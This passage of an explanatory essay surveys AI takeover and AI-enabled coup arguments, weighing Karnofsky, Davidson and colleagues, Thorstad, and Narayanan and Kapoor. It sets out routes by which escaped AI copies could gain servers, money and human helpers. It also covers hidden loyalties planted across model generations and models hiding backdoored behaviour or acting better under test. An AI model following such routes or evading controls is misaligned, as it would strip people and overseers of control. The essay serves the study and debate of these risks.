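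Karnofsky also considers a world in which people run very few advanced AI systems. He thinks this could be more dangerous in some ways, because an escaped system would have a lot of computing power available to it. It could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some people and earn money to rent more servers. From outside, the operation might look like a trading firm. Models have since copied themselves to vulnerable machines in tests, but the researchers chose the targets and provided the hardware. No test has combined copying with recruiting allies and earning enough money to keep growing.

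### Coups without accomplices

A coup is a documented plan in which a small group takes control of a state by force or threat. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, if the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. But even a few battalions contain many people who can refuse to take part. Established democracies rarely see coups, partly because soldiers stay loyal to the state and expect other soldiers to do the same.

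Officials can refuse too. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office. A third official carried out the order, but the public learned from the refusals that something was wrong.

Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is only about 1%. Copies of an AI system usually respond alike in similar situations, so if the commanders were 20 copies of one system with an 80% chance of being willing to obey, the chance that all 20 obey would be close to 80%. This similarity could also help the defenders, because a model that reliably refused would leave the plotters without commanders.

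Davidson and colleagues describe how a leader could come to control such a force. Their scenarios require AI that surpasses human experts and can operate robots that fully replace soldiers. They think competition between countries could push armies to adopt it quickly. A coup might then proceed as follows:

1. A government replaces many of its soldiers and officials with AI systems.
2. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the systems follow orders from the top. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first.
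3. The head of state orders the systems to seize power, perhaps using legal arguments that other AI systems have written to persuade them.
4. AI systems take over the work of anyone who strikes or resigns in protest. In time they can replace the leader's own supporters as well.

The plan is still a coup, and every stage has a human precedent. Rulers have long wanted loyal troops and have often replaced striking workers. But human rulers have to keep winning people's cooperation, while an AI workforce might be designed to cooperate.

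Davidson and colleagues imagine a less visible method, in which a company's chief executive first replaces its researchers with obedient AI systems, then tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation designs the next, until an army buys a system that passes its tests but will follow the executive's orders. Because developers can derive a whole workforce from one model, a single hidden loyalty could affect all of it. Experiments had already shown that a model can conceal a trained behaviour until a trigger appears.

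A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping the best systems to itself. A Forethought forecast gives a 40% chance that better software alone brings three ordinary years of AI progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. With that large a lead, a company's leaders might be able to hack into military robots or secretly build their own. Building robots secretly is the only one of the four military routes in *AI-Enabled Coups* that doesn't require the army to have already adopted AI.

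### Plotters and their AI systems

In these coups, people are trying to take power, and the AI systems might do exactly what they are told without seeking power themselves. Better alignment with the plotters' wishes would make the coup easier, so this danger would remain even if developers could make AI follow any goal they chose. In Karnofsky's argument, by contrast, the AI systems seek control for themselves, and people are either victims or recruits.

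People could start a coup that ends with an AI in charge. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems with hidden aims of their own might help the plotters and later take power from them. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argues that a coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotters must trust the AI to seize power for them and can't easily use other people to control it. The commenter adds that if the AI then handed power to the plotters, that would be evidence that its alignment worked.

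Like human coup leaders, the plotters also cannot test in advance whether their forces will stay loyal once those forces hold power. A human general who betrays a leader still needs soldiers to follow him, but a disloyal AI workforce may consist of copies that already share the same goal.

### Why an agent might not seek that much power

Most arguments that AI would try to take over begin with instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money and staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this idea is too weak to support the conclusion. He separates three claims:

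- power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them;
- many intelligent agents would probably pursue power;
- many would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI could likewise find power useful and still refuse to take it from everyone because of the harm involved.

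A misaligned system would not necessarily try to take power. One that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no obvious reason to overthrow them. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers humanity, or care so much about something else that it would do so anyway. Thorstad sees little evidence that ordinary training errors grow this large in models that understand moral reasons. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, the model refused and explained why.

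However, a model's answer to a direct question is weak evidence. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 often continued an attack that it recognised as harmful, though only to get a flag, not to control humanity.

Thorstad also criticises a mathematical argument from Turner and colleagues (2021). In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If every way of assigning values to the states is equally likely, shutdown is best only one time in ten. Most possible sets of values therefore favour staying on, which keeps more options open.

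Thorstad replies that one could add a thousand harmless states, called "Dreamland", where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would choose Dreamland. Designers would then have an easy way to make AI safe. But if this conclusion is wrong because the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

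His other objection is that training doesn't choose values at random. A decent upbringing makes a person unlikely to prefer robbing an old woman to helping her across the street, and adding blackmail and murder to the person's options doesn't make them any more likely to become a criminal. Similarly, even an imperfect training process could make some harmful values very improbable.

These objections limit what one can infer from Karnofsky's argument but don't refute it. He assumed the motive and asked whether the attack could succeed. He thought that if it could, that was reason to worry even before analyzing motives, but how much to worry depends on how likely the motive is. However, a takeover doesn't require many kinds of agent to want total power. If 49 out of 50 models had no such aim, Thorstad's third claim would be false, but the fiftieth might still have millions of copies.

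Thorstad's critique is weaker against the coup argument because some people do want that much power. He says that only very few humans seek to control the whole world, but with an AI workforce, those few would no longer have to persuade so many others.

### Capable but not powerful

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that capable AI would gain much power. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) defines power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they expect people to keep that ability. Human biology has changed little since prehistoric times, so people's power comes mostly from tools and knowledge. As AI improves, the people who use it will become more capable too, so they compare AI with people assisted by AI rather than people working alone.

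They also think that extra intelligence would help little in some areas. A chess program can calculate its way to moves that no human finds, but an election depends on events that nobody can calculate. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They note that earlier persuasion tests involved only small requests, such as changing a belief or giving a £20 bonus to charity. Someone who agrees to that might still refuse to hand over a company's servers.

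This objection doesn't defeat Karnofsky's argument, which assumes only human-level persuasion. Suppose one person in 10,000 would help an AI, and the copies contact 10 million people. They would find about a thousand helpers without any unusual skill. But contacting more people would also make the search harder to hide. Almost 10 million people would refuse, and if only 1% of them reported the approach, the authorities would receive about 100,000 reports. A reviewer at the technology publisher O'Reilly, who is otherwise sympathetic to *AI as Normal Technology*, complains that it only touches on the risks of AI acting at such volume and speed.

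Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in limiting what a system can do. An organisation can give each AI only the access its task requires, audit its work, make its actions reversible and stop it automatically when something looks wrong. They add that a system normally has to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly would not be given control of a factory.

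Copies could pass such tests by behaving well until they had enough power, as Karnofsky imagines. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can study by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to detect it. The problem is at least difficult, since AISI could not tell whether Anthropic's newer models behaved better because of their training or because they suspected they were being tested.

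The controls also depend on people who want to keep them. In a coup, the person who gives the orders may also control the audits and access limits. An AI that obeyed a president without question would look reliable in every test the president's staff designed. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so they do not address the case that worries Davidson and colleagues most.

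The disagreement is partly about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI in their most important work, which would leave time to improve the controls. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, objects that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that doesn't show it will keep behaving like earlier technologies. But forecasts of a sudden takeover can also oversimplify institutions. Karnofsky, for example, says much more about how copies could acquire servers and weapons than about how courts, banks or unions would respond. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who treat advanced AI as if it would magically dissolve human institutions.

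### Copies on the other side

Defenders can run copies too. A company could have some copies search its software for weaknesses while others monitor its agents, and governments could do the same on a larger scale. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this will often favour defenders, who can examine their own systems and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one commenter more cautiously suggests that trustworthy AI systems might be able to stop dangerous ones, depending on whether attack or defence turns out to be easier.

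Karnofsky replies that the defenders' copies might join the attack. If AI systems everywhere share a goal that people don't, it makes little difference that rival companies and governments each have their own. This reply relies heavily on his assumption that the systems would coordinate. He says only that they could, for example, open email accounts and write to one another, and does not explain why models from competing companies would share a goal.

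Even copies of one model can have different instructions, memories and tasks. They can pick up bad habits from one another, as in Vaid's cheating experiments, but neither this nor their shared weights guarantees a common plan.

A larger conspiracy also has more members who could expose it. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-million chance of telling a human, a plot among 143,000 copies would stay secret about 87% of the time. Among 300 million copies, about 300 would tell a human, so the plot would have practically no chance of staying secret. But the copies' choices would not really be independent. A model that never reported such plots would keep the secret however many copies it had. The copies might not even need to discuss a plan, because each could recognise the same opportunity and respond in the same way.

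To stop this kind of agreement from spreading through a whole army, Davidson and colleagues recommend that several companies supply the army's AI, that commands pass through several officials, and that weapons have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on a neural network's judgement. These measures restore some of the independent refusals that automation removes.

They also want the systems to refuse illegal orders, but someone has to decide what the law means when it is disputed. If the systems always deferred to a committee, its members could use them to stage a coup of their own. Today, soldiers and officials would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, but an AI trained to accept the court's every ruling would obey it.

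Using several suppliers helps only if their systems are independent. Two companies might sell an army different robots but design them with the same AI model, and a secret loyalty in that model could then be passed on to every robot the army owned.
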